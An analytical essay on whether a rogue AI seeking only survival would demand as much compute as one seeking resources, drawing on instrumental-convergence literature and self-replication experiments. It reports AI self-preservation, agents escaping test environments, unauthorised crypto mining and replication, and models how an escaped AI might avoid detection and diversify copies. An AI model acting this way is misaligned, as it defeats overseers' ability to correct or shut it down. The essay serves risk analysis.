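# Self-preservation, resource acquisition and a rogue AI's demand for inference compute

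## The question and the ideas it rests on

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of the people responsible for it and pursues goals they did not authorise. Like any other program, it can act only while a computer is running it, so it needs computing power. For nearly two decades, writers on AI safety have argued that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself and to gather resources. How these two tendencies relate is less clear. An AI whose only goal was to go on existing might settle for a few machines and avoid attention, or it might end up taking every machine it could reach, much as an AI whose goal was to have machines would.

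Suppose that two AI systems have escaped their developers and now run on rented servers. One, the survivor, tries to keep at least one copy of itself running indefinitely. The other, the accumulator, tries to get as much computing power as it can. The scenario is imaginary, but some people take it seriously as a forecast. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies. In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, he describes an AI that contacts a cloud provider, moves onto hardware its developer does not control, and either pays for the service or runs there without the paying customer's knowledge.

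An observer probably couldn't tell the survivor from the accumulator at first by what they do. Both need money to rent computing power, because the survivor needs some to keep running and the accumulator must keep running to accumulate more. Both also have reason to place a copy with another provider in case the current one closes the account, and both do better if nobody notices them. Even complete billing records for the first month might not distinguish them. Any difference would show later, if the survivor reaches a point where it has enough computing power and stops acquiring more while the accumulator continues.

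### Goals, expected utility and compute

Saying that an AI "wants" something is shorthand and implies nothing about feelings. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) describes artificial agents, very roughly, as systems that have goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and that do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals.

An agent's final goals matter to it for their own sake, and its instrumental goals matter because they help with something else. If a woman studies Portuguese to talk with her grandmother, the conversations are a final goal, or close to one, and the grammar exercises are an instrumental goal. The exercises would lose their point if her grandmother learned English. The two imagined AIs both seek computing power and survival, which is why they look so alike in the first month. For the accumulator, computing power is the final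 goal and survival is instrumental, while for the survivor it is the other way round.

Agents rarely know what their actions will lead to, so the theory needs a way to compare gambles. The usual one is expected utility. Give each possible outcome a number for how much the agent values it (its utility), multiply by the probability of that outcome if the agent takes a given action, and add up the results:

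EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

A market trader who cares only about her takings must decide the night before whether to load her van with ice cream or soup. There is a 30% chance of a hot day. Ice cream would bring in £200 on a hot day and £20 on a cold one, so its expected takings are 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 20 = £74. Soup would bring in £40 on a hot day and £110 on a cold one, so its expected takings are £89. A maximiser is an agent that always takes the option with the highest expected utility, so a maximising trader loads the soup. She would do the same if the gap were only a penny. This indifference to the size of the gain distinguishes a maximiser from an agent that accepts anything good enough, and it matters a good deal when an AI is deciding whether to add one more server.

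Calling an agent a maximiser describes how it chooses but leaves open what it values, which could be paperclips or world peace. Tarsney assumes that agents are maximisers because this is standard in this literature, but calls the assumption substantive and doubts the popular argument that any sufficiently optimised agent must become a maximiser. So an agent that wants to survive may maximise its chance of surviving, or it may do something less demanding.

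Developers use computing power, or compute, both to make a model and to run it. Training compute is used to make the model, by running it over enormous amounts of data and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Inference compute is used to run the finished model each time it reads something, reasons or acts. A rogue AI that has a copy of its own weights doesn't have to repeat the expensive training, but it needs inference compute for as long as it runs. Its footprint is the amount of inference compute it holds, together with the number of copies it keeps running.

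### Survival and resources on one list

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to share some instrumental ones. Its two main sources are *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) and *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). Omohundro argued that an AI with a harmless-looking goal may still behave harmfully unless its designers take care. He identified several "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them, and included self-protection and resource acquisition among them. Bostrom gave the thesis its name and its usual wording, which is that achieving certain things would make an agent more likely to realise its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list includes self-preservation, keeping one's final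 goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. He is wary of the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and points out that people with all sorts of aims file tax returns without having a drive to do so.

Self-preservation and resource acquisition are thus on the same list for the same kind of reason, but they differ in whether they can be completed. At any given moment an agent is either running or it isn't, so an agent that aims to be running on January 1 will either have achieved that aim on that date or have failed. Resource acquisition has no such point of completion, because an agent with a thousand servers could still have more.

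(There is a complication. Survival up to a date can be complete, but an agent looking ahead to that date can always try to be a little more certain of reaching it. Whether the survivor has a stopping point depends heavily on what it makes of that last sliver of doubt.)

Needing enough computing power to run is different from wanting more of it, but the two are easy to confuse. The standard illustration is a chess robot whose goal is to win as many games as possible. In Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), which restates the case, the robot needs computational resources to run its algorithms and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, and "therefore" develops subgoals to acquire more computational power and more money. But a robot that is playing chess already has the computing power it needs to run. It has reason to want more because its goal is to win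 "as many games as possible." The goal of staying in existence contains no such phrase, at least on its face, so it takes further argument to show that an agent with that goal would also want more.

Later writers often group self-preservation and resource acquisition under power, meaning the ability to bring about whichever of a wide range of outcomes one wants. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats self-preservation as a special case of power-seeking, because shutdown would reduce a model's power to zero. That seems right, but it only shows that a self-preserving model has reason to keep some power, and doesn't establish how much.

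Bostrom called it "entirely unwarranted" to suppose that a superintelligence with no rivals would have no reason to gather resources beyond "some modest level", for instance whatever it needs to run its mind along with some virtual reality.

### Use, pursuit and amount

That verdict combines claims about whether an AI has a use for more compute, whether it would on balance try to get more, and how much it would try to get. One of these claims can be true while another is false. People who argue about rogue AI often establish the first and then write as if they had settled the other two.

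An agent has a use for something if getting it for free would help at least somewhat. To predict that the agent will actually try to get it, we have to compare doing so with everything else the agent could do, including leaving things as they are. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of a plane ticket. If you want to get to San Francisco, paying someone $20,000 for a ticket would be better than staying at home, but you won't do it, because someone else sells the ticket for $400.

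An example with invented numbers shows how the three questions differ. Suppose the survivor runs on one server, which has a 10% chance of failing for good within the year. A copy on a second server, which fails independently, would cut the chance of losing both to 1%. But each new account carries a 3% chance that the provider notices something odd and investigators then trace and shut down every copy. With two servers, the survivor's chance of lasting the year is 0.97 × 0.99, or about 96%, up from 90%. With three, it is 0.97² × 0.999, or about 94%. The third server is useful as a guard against hardware failure, but the added risk of detection outweighs that benefit. On these numbers, the survivor would therefore seek one extra server.

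The accumulator faces the same risks but chooses differently. If it values only the number of working servers it holds at the end of the year, three servers are worth about 2.5 to it in expectation and two only about 1.7. It therefore adds a third server, at which point an observer could tell the two AIs apart, and keeps adding until it has 33. By then, the chance that investigators shut down the whole operation has reached 62%.

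In this toy case, the accumulator also stops. There is no limit to how much it wants, but each new account puts all the others at risk, and eventually the next one isn't worth it. The survivor's restraint comes entirely from the 3% risk of discovery. If that risk were zero and servers were free, a third server would raise its chance of lasting the year to 99.9%, a fourth would raise it to 99.99%, and another would always be worth adding. The survivor and the accumulator would then look the same indefinitely.

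So a rogue AI's demand for compute depends heavily on the price and on the risk that getting it will expose the AI. Bostrom had in mind a superintelligence with mature technology and no serious opposition, which could obtain further resources more and more easily. He says that agents without such technology "may often find it not cost-effective" to invest in getting more, and that competition between agents of similar power may have the same effect. A rogue AI that rents servers by the month and hides from their owners is very different from the case he was most confident about.

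### The dispute over the word "rogue"

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Reports of similar episodes followed, and "rogue" became the usual word for all of them, though several critics think it is the wrong word.

The critics' main objection is that the agents were pursuing goals people had given them. "AI agents did exactly what they were trained to do," says Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, in Gulf News, and he blames very lax security for the rest. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* calls the episode "Obedience, not rebellion" because the agents broke containment to serve an assigned goal more perfectly. It argues that they lack agency in the proper sense, which it defines as the capacity to originate one's own goals.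 Other critics worry more about blame. Homeland Security News Wire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem* complains that talk of agents going rogue makes it seem that the companies could have done little about it. The Los Angeles Times commentary *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) goes further, arguing that the bots are still under the control of their handlers, who encouraged the behaviour and stopped watching.

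Part of the disagreement is over definitions. In Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots*, Rowan Howard-Jones, a researcher who helped track a fleet of agents running on Tencent's cloud, roughly defines rogue behaviour as acting outside the bounds of a task. Her example is an agent that hacks into your bank when you ask for your balance without giving it your login details. Stricter definitions also consider the agent's goal. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) reserves "rogue AI" for AI that has escaped human control and is pursuing its own goals. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), "rogue replication" means that agents copy themselves, secure compute, evade shutdown and persist beyond the task they were deployed for, all without authorisation.

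One courier might break into a locked yard to deliver a parcel on time, while another might stop answering the phone and use the company's van to start a removals business. Howard-Jones's definition covers both. The stricter definitions cover only the second, as does the definition of a rogue AI as one that pursues ends nobody authorised. By that standard, the critics have a good case about Hugging Face, because the agents used unauthorised methods on a task that OpenAI had set. It is harder to accept that the agents were under control the whole time, because they were breaking into another company's servers and, on the critics' own account, their handlers had stopped watching.

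The critics' point has much less bearing on the question about compute, because the convergence argument never required an AI to invent its own goals. The chess robot got its goal from its builders, and according to the argument it would still resist being unplugged. A fully rogue AI could also still appear, even though none has so far. In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, expects that many agents will act with no principal, meaning no person or organisation able to control them or answer for what they do. The critics' point does matter for interpreting the evidence. An assigned task usually comes to an end, and an agent that only wants to finish it has no further use for a server afterwards, whereas an agent trying to survive will keep needing one.

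## What inference compute gives a rogue AI

How much computing power an escaped AI needs in order to run depends mostly on the size of its model. The weights have to sit in a computer's memory while the model runs, and the memory they take up is easy to work out:

memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A parameter is one of the numbers that make up the weights. Developers often store each one in 16 bits, but they can round it to 4 bits, or half a byte, usually with a modest loss of quality. At 4 bits, a model with 26 billion parameters needs about 13 GB of memory, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 500 GB.

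Real models need somewhat more memory than this. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, put a Google model with one billion parameters on a cheap single-board computer with 4 GB of memory. At 4 bits per parameter the file should have been 500 MB, but it was 768 MB, presumably because some parts of the model stay at higher precision. A running model also needs memory for the text it is processing. For a trillion parameters, 550 to 600 GB is more realistic.

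An H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips, has 80 GB of memory, so eight of them could hold the trillion-parameter model. At an illustrative $2.50 an hour per chip (rates vary a lot), the AI would pay $480 a day, or about $175,000 a year. The 26-billion-parameter model would fit on one chip, for $60 a day. The newsletter Import AI (2026) relays the writer Dwarkesh Patel's argument that compute may become ten or more times as expensive in the coming years, as AI systems bid for it.

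An AI needs a minimum amount of compute to run. The large model needs all eight chips, so it could not run on four, and it would not need a ninth to keep running. A copy stored on a disk needs no inference compute, though whether it counts as surviving is a separate question. An AI would have a reason to acquire more than the minimum only if it could use the extra compute for something else.

### Thinking longer and thinking faster

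One thing it could do is think for longer. Developers already sell this as a setting: DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents* lists five levels of reasoning effort for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Extra effort can go into a longer chain of reasoning or into several attempts at the same problem, and the second case is simple enough to calculate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the AI can recognise a success, then the chance that at least one of k attempts works is

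1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a one-in-three chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 70% after three attempts and 98% after ten. The tenth attempt adds less than one percentage point. On a harder problem, where each attempt has a 1% chance, ten attempts reach only about 10% and a hundred reach 63%, so it is worth making many more attempts. But each further attempt adds less than the one before, and if the model lacks knowledge that the problem requires, all the attempts may fail.

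More compute can also make an AI faster. How much that helps depends on how quickly others act. Suppose a cloud provider takes an hour to investigate and close a suspicious account. An AI that needs three days to plan a move to another provider will lose the account first, while one that needs ten minutes will probably get away. Cutting the ten minutes to one gains it little unless the provider speeds up as well. So the survivor needs to be fast enough to stay ahead of whoever is looking for it. The accumulator earns more each month the faster it works, and there is no obvious speed at which that stops being true.

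### More copies

Additional copies can work in parallel or serve as spares, and the two uses need different hardware arrangements. Many copies can share one set of weights in memory, so a server just big enough for one copy of a large model can usually run several at once at little extra cost. Copies on the same server are useless as spares, because one person with access to the power switch can stop them all.

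How much the extra workers achieve depends on whether the work divides. If a fraction s of a job has to be done in sequence, then n copies finish it faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

With s at 10%, ten copies finish the job about 5 times as fast, a hundred copies finish it about 9 times as fast, and no number of copies can finish it more than 10 times as fast. This limit applies to a single job. An AI with an endless supply of separate jobs can double its output by doubling its copies. The accumulator has such a supply for as long as anyone will pay for its work. The survivor has far fewer jobs, such as paying the rent and watching for trouble.

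In the earlier example with rented servers, each spare cut the risk from hardware failure by a factor of ten because the servers failed independently. Suppose there is also a 2% chance of an event that would destroy every copy at once, such as a software update that removes the AI from all machines of one type. Ignoring the risk of detection, the AI's chance of lasting the year is then 88.2% with one server, 97.0% with two and 97.9% with three, and adding more identical servers never raises it above 98%. To do better, the AI needs a copy on a different kind of machine or in a different country.

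### Compute, money and energy

Money also helps with almost any goal, and an AI can turn compute into money by renting out processing time, doing paid work, or mining cryptocurrency (performing calculations in return for digital coins). It can then use the money to buy more compute. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions a December 2025 report by scientists linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, in which an experimental agent mined cryptocurrency without permission.

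A rogue AI can trade compute for money, but it also needs compute to run. If it has a million dollars and no computer, it can't spend the money unless a person or another program acts for it. It also stops without electricity, but electricity is no use to it without chips. People depend on food in a similar way, but an AI can also use extra compute to run more copies of itself.

Unused compute also can't be saved for later, unlike money. An AI worried about next year would therefore do better to save money than to rent idle servers, provided that prices stay roughly the same and somebody will still rent to it. If it expects the price increase that Patel describes, or expects providers to start checking customers' identities, it has a reason to get machines early. It might then hold more compute than it currently uses, purely out of caution.

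### Fifteen television boxes

In October 2026 Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), which reports experiments on whether a model could run on, and spread between, cheap internet-connected household devices. The team bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes at about $55 each and split Gemma4-26B-A4B, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, across them. Together the boxes generated 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day. A token is a piece of text averaging about three quarters of an English word, so this is about 25,000 words a day.

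The model can run on hardware that costs only $825, but too slowly to do much. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, Anthropic estimates that the model would need 71 to 150 hours to set itself up on new hardware. Qwen3.5-9B, a Chinese model with 9 billion parameters, would need 28 to 51 hours.

La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) explains that each of the 15 boxes carries two of the model's layers. Layers are successive stages of calculation, and every token has to pass through all of them, so the model stops if any one box drops out. If each box has a 99% chance of staying connected for a day, the chance that all 15 do is only 86%. With two boxes for each pair of layers, 30 in all, the chance that the model runs without interruption rises to 99.85%. Even an AI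 that wanted only to keep running on these devices would therefore have good reason to use twice as many.

Zhou and Freeman also tested whether models could carry out the steps needed to spread. Qwen3.5-9B got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware, from hobbyists' boards to data-centre chips. In a separate test on a closed network of eight simulated Android devices, GLM-5.2, a much larger Chinese model, set up a working model on all eight in four of five trials and on seven in the other. No other openly available model in the test completed the process by itself. The researchers left the devices without password protection and describe the results as an upper bound on real-world success.

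Tom's Hardware points out that GLM-5.2, with 744 billion parameters, was too big for the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device instead of copying itself. The models that could fit on the devices made too many mistakes to complete the sequence. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's capability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. The forecast is based on an index of general ability, so it assumes that a small model with GLM-5.2's overall score would also match it at this particular task. That is plausible, but the experiments don't test it.

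Reactions to the post were mixed. According to the Otago Daily Times' *Anthropic warns AI models may soon self-replicate*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called it an interesting technical paper with a strong hint of "vendor exaggeration". He said that running a small model on cheap televisions does not make a security crisis. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more worried, because a program that improvises its way onto new devices and depends on no central service may have no single place where anyone can shut it down. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology treated the post as a hypothetical and said that nobody yet knows how likely the scenario is.

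Anthropic's own figures support Martin on the amount of compute at stake. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, mostly TV boxes, had more than two million machines at its peak. Anthropic estimates that a fleet of that size could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model, with the combined output of roughly 40 H100s. A rogue AI could rent that many H100s for $100 an hour, at $2.50 each. Tom's Hardware adds that moving multi-gigabyte models between household devices would create so much network traffic that it would be very easy to detect.

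Li worries instead about whether anyone could get rid of such an AI, and the figures on that are less comforting. When internet providers quarantined customers whose devices belonged to an earlier network called Mirai, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days, according to La Nouvelle Tribune, compared with 74% where customers received no notice. If a clean-up removed 92% of a fleet as large as Kimwolf's, 160,000 devices would remain. In principle, that is enough to run more than 10,000 slow copies of the AI, if the surviving devices could find one another and regroup. The fleet would be almost worthless for useful work, but it might still be enough for the AI to survive.

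Saxton's reply, ten days after Anthropic's post, describes a one-billion-parameter model running on a single-board computer. The model had three rules and a list of three household devices it could control. It followed the rules, but it turned "about a third" into 33 and switched on a garage light that was not on the list. A model this small can run almost anywhere, but it probably could not keep itself running for long.

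### Getting compute and keeping it

A rogue AI could run on hardware other than TV boxes. Zhou and Freeman imagine a model that scams people for compute credits (Cybernews, *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*) or one that rapidly breaks into data centres. Their experiments did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres (The Korea Times, *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns*, 2026). Other researchers have tested models on more powerful hardware.

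RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that Black, Stickland and colleagues published in 2025 for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), breaks autonomous replication into four parts: obtaining resources, copying the weights out of the developer's systems, getting the copy to run on new compute, and staying there for a long time. They concluded that models at the time posed no credible threat of self-replication but succeeded at many of the components and were improving rapidly. AISI found that the best models did consistently well at obtaining compute, for instance at navigating a cloud provider's website, but struggled to replicate onto the compute and to keep their access to it.

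This unevenness matters especially for the survivor, which benefits more from being able to keep a server than from being able to acquire one. An AI that can rent a server but loses it within a week has to keep renting, and each new account is another chance for someone to notice it. AISI also cautions that a model that passes every component task might still fail to combine them.

A year later, Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) tested the steps in combination. Agents had to break into another computer, install a copy of a model there and start it running with the same instructions, so that the copy could repeat the process. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%. Twelve months earlier, Live Science reports, Anthropic's best models had succeeded in 6% of attempts and OpenAI's in none. However, both 2026 models were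 copying the openly available weights of Qwen, not their own. Opus 4.6 therefore showed that it could start a different, smaller AI elsewhere, which is much easier than moving itself.

Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in 33% of attempts and needed only one data-centre chip to run. The Decoder reports that in one trial it moved from the United States to Canada, Finland and India, leaving a working copy in each country, and that successful copies took about 50 minutes on average. Anthropic later found that models of up to 30 billion parameters can't yet reliably complete the whole sequence. The two results are slightly in tension, though the tasks and hardware differed and a one-in-three success rate isn't reliable. Still, the Qwen result suggests that small models are closer to completing the sequence reliably than the TV-box experiments alone would indicate.

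The conditions favoured the agents. Palisade had given the target computers known security weaknesses, and each target must have had hardware that could run the copied model, which most computers lack. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, who compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and said that the results might look far less scary in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. The tests also measure what models can do when people ask them to replicate, so they are no evidence that any model would try it unasked.

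### From existing to working

A rogue AI can exist on little inference compute, but it will work much more slowly. Qwen3.6-27B, running on a data-centre chip, broke into a computer and started a copy of itself there in about 50 minutes. A model of almost the same size running on 15 TV boxes would need at least 71 hours for the set-up alone, or about 85 times as long. This ratio is rough because the tasks aren't identical.

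If the AI on the TV boxes sold its 34,000 tokens a day at a dollar per million, it would earn about 3 cents a day. If each box draws 5 watts and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the boxes use 27 cents of power a day. The AI couldn't cover its own electricity, let alone replace a broken box, so it could keep running only while someone else paid, knowingly or not. The trillion-parameter model may well be able to do work that people will pay adequately for, but it must pay $480 a day, and the provider will turn it off if it misses a payment.

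The cost of survival depends on how much work survival takes. If nobody is looking for the AI and somebody else pays for the power, a few hundred dollars' worth of hardware may be enough, and anything beyond a few spare machines would add little. If the AI has to earn the money to rent its hardware, notice an investigation and move before the provider closes its account, it needs a model good enough to do those things and hardware fast enough to do them in time. At the illustrative prices above, that could cost 200 times as much in the first year alone, even though the AI's only goal is still to keep existing.

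## The argument that almost any goal calls for more resources

Even an AI that has to earn its rent and dodge investigators needs only a limited amount of compute to do so. Omohundro and Bostrom nevertheless argue that almost any final goal gives a capable agent reason to go on gathering resources. Neither of them lists his premises, but the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. More resources would help an agent achieve almost any final goal.
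2. A capable enough agent will see that they would help.
3. An agent that sees this will try to get more resources.
4. Almost no final goal includes anything that tells the agent when it has enough.

Therefore, a capable agent with almost any final goal will keep acquiring resources without limit.

Omohundro covers premises 1 to 3 in a few lines about a chess robot that wants to play better and ends up "breaking into computers and robbing banks". He adds that agents will want resources early, so that they can use them for longer and keep others from using them. Bostrom gets from premise 1 to premise 3 with the word "implying" in his definition of instrumental convergence. He also states premise 2, that a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would help it. He gives more space to premise 4, which most affects the amount of compute.

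### An agent that only calculates pi

Bostrom's clearest case for premise 4 is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. The decimals never end, and more computers would produce them faster. Such an agent would often have reason to acquire "an unlimited amount of physical resources" and, if it could, to eliminate threats to itself and its goal. He notes that human beings might be threats and that "they certainly constitute physical resources". The agent has no hostility toward people and would cooperate with them as long as it expected cooperation to yield more decimals than destroying them would.

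Some invented numbers show how odd this agent's life could be. Suppose it expects its owners to switch it off in 12 months. It can use its computers to work on pi, or it can rent them out and spend the income on more computers, which doubles their number every month. If it rents them out for k months and then works on pi until the end, the amount of work it gets done, measured in months of its original computers' time, is

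2^k × (12 − k)

If the agent starts on pi at once, it gets 12 months' worth of work done. If it spends ten months renting out computers and then two months on pi, it gets 2,048 months' worth done, about 170 times as much. So even an agent that cares only about pi spends most of the year renting out computers.

But if doubling takes six months, doubling once gives the agent twice as many computers for half the time, so it ends up with the same 12 months' worth of computing. If its owners plan to switch it off after one month, it should start on pi immediately. (With no deadline, starting a month later would always yield more decimals in the long run, so a strict maximiser might never calculate one.) So even for a goal that nobody can ever complete, whether gathering resources comes first depends on the rate of growth and the time available.

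### When more is no help

Premise 1 is the least controversial, partly because it is easy to satisfy. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) builds it in as a condition, using the example of an agent that wants to play good chess, where "having more resources helps you play". Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, makes a related complaint about power. If we define power as the ability to pursue your ends without incurring costs, it is of course useful, but birthday candles are also useful if they have no costs.

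Gallow also imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Hoarding resources first would only delay the milk. This is a partial objection to premise 1, because some resources would still help Sia. If a bicycle were standing by the door, she would presumably take it. But she has no reason to spend a week earning the money for a van, so the example is a stronger objection to premise 3. It also creates a difficulty for premise 4, because a delivery has an obvious end, though Bostrom argues that an agent with a fixed target could always use more resources to check that it had reached the target.

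Bostrom himself notes that intelligence requires storage and processing, and that an agent may be better off with less of it. His example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs. He thinks it is harder to have too many resources in general, because an agent with mature technology could convert matter and energy into almost anything, including backup systems and defences. Tarsney, who is broadly sympathetic to the argument, also treats money, energy and compute as all-purpose resources, but says that it takes "quite a bit of idealization" to assume that they help with every end.

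Premise 1 seems true enough for goals that take time and can go wrong, so long as the resources are free.

### Noticing the opportunity

An agent could also fail to notice that more resources would help. In the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out conditions for the kind of power-seeking that people worry about from rogue AI. He groups them under agency, motivation and incentives, and the agency conditions bear on premise 2. The AI has to be able to make plans and choose between them. Its plans have to drive what it does, unlike a business plan that a language model writes for a customer. It has to stick with a plan long enough to carry it out, and the options it considers have to include going rogue.

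Most employees have probably never considered embezzling from their company. Carlsmith points out that this is reassuring if they would reject the idea as soon as it came up, but alarming if they would gladly do it. He would be uneasy if everyone's safety depended on a superintelligence continuing to make the mistake of overlooking an option it would gladly take. He thinks current AI agents already meet most of the agency conditions, at least weakly, and that companies are trying to build agents that meet them better. Premise 2 therefore looks fairly secure for the agents people worry about.

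### Useful things that nobody pursues

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the thesis runs together claims that need separate support. He distinguishes three:

- Goal Realization: several things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
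- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. So Goal Realization is true of him and money, but the corresponding claim about robbing banks is false.

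Gallow makes the same distinction with a different example. He says that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one, because the attempt would take too much of his time and probably fail.

The two examples work for different reasons. Thorstad assumes that he would get away with the robbery, so his other values are what hold him back. The pi calculator has no other values, so the bank example doesn't apply to it. But Gallow's reason does apply, because even the pi calculator loses computing time if it spends a year on a business that fails. Omohundro's chess robot and Bostrom's pi calculator each have a single simple goal, and much of the disagreement is about whether real AI systems will resemble them or will have many competing concerns, as people do.

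Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires still more. Thorstad notes that most people want to be paid every month, but far fewer seek money or power at great expense to others, and hardly anyone seeks total and permanent control over humanity. He thinks people don't seek such control partly because they expect to fail, but also because most find the prospect unappealing. An AI might likewise rent a second server, or break into a thousand, without wanting anything close to all the world's servers.

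### How bad would its goals have to be?

A common argument for the catastrophic claim is that developers will fail to give AI systems the goals they intended. Thorstad replies that this failure also comes in degrees. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. An AI would cause a catastrophe only if it cared very little about the harm of disempowering humanity, or cared so much about something else that an achievable amount of it would outweigh that harm.

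Goals do go wrong in training. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to put a bucket over its head because its developers rewarded it for having few visibly unwatered tomatoes. Another, trained to open chests with keys, learned to value the keys as well. In an environment with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

As with the keys, but on a larger scale, an AI that trains on many tasks where extra compute helps might come to want compute for its own sake. It would then be an accumulator, whatever its developers had intended. Carlsmith considers it a real possibility that training would turn power from a means into an end. But he notes that this is a different argument, because it depends on how a particular AI acquired its goals rather than on what would be useful for almost any goal.

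Thorstad doubts that such examples scale up, because many of them involve very simple systems. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise a terrible plan when someone describes it, but it is weak evidence about what an agent would do in the middle of a long task. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could presumably also have explained why people shouldn't break into other companies' computers. Still, breaking into one company is far from disempowering humanity, and Thorstad is right that no existing example of a goal going wrong comes close to that.

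### When seeking power pays

Carlsmith's conditions on motivation and incentives specify more exactly when premise 3 holds. On motivation, the AI has to care about outcomes in the world over a period long enough to acquire power and then use it. If it has to finish a coding task in the next ten minutes, it may not have time to hack into extra compute, even if the compute would help. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial reason to build AI systems with unlimited time horizons. But a customer might well want an AI to manage a retirement portfolio or help a company grow over five years, and training could also give an AI a longer horizon than its designers intended.

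The incentive condition is that going rogue has to be better, by the AI's own standards, than its best alternative. Carlsmith illustrates this with an employee who is considering hacking her company's payment system. She has about an even chance of getting away with $10 million, after which she would have to live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money in those circumstances, how much she minds lying and stealing, how bad it would be to get caught, and how happy she is in her job.

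Carlsmith doesn't assume that an AI calculates exact expected values. For an agent that does, and that minds the lying and stealing equally whether or not it succeeds, going rogue pays if

p × G + (1 − p) × F − C > S

Here p is the chance of success, G is the value of what the agent would gain, F is the value of failing (usually negative), C is how much it minds what it would have to do, and S is the value of its best peaceful alternative. Suppose the employee puts the gain at 50, failure at −40, the lying and stealing at 5 and her present life at 10. With an even chance of success, the theft is worth 25 − 20 − 5 = 0 to her, which is less than 10, so she stays in her job. She would steal only if the chance of success were above 61%. If the consequences of failure were trivial, so that F was 0 instead of −40, a chance above 30% would be enough.

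The money would be useful to her in every version of this story, but what she does depends on the other terms, which writers on AI risk have often left out. Carlsmith criticizes this omission and says he was somewhat guilty of it in his own 2021 report on power-seeking AI. He is one of the best-known defenders of the power-seeking argument, and Thorstad attacks his formulation of it, but the two largely agree on this point.

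### What changes if the agent is very capable

Defenders reply that these other terms shrink as an agent becomes more capable. Carlsmith describes the extreme case, a superintelligence that could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Failure would be so unlikely that it would hardly have to consider it. Its dislike of particular actions would also matter less, because it could probably find a route that avoided them. Its choice would then depend only on whether it preferred the result to the best peaceful alternative. In the employee's case, if the chance of success is 99% and nothing along the way bothers her, success only has to be worth more than about 10.5, compared with the 10 she already has. A modest use for the extra resources would then be enough, so almost any agent that would find them useful would also pursue them.

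In Bostrom's version of the argument, an advanced agent could colonise much of the reachable universe by building one self-replicating spacecraft, assuming that nobody else lives there. Because this would take so little effort, even an agent that cared only about its home planet would have reason to harvest resources elsewhere. It could use the extra matter to build computers that work out better uses for the planet and ever stronger defences around it.

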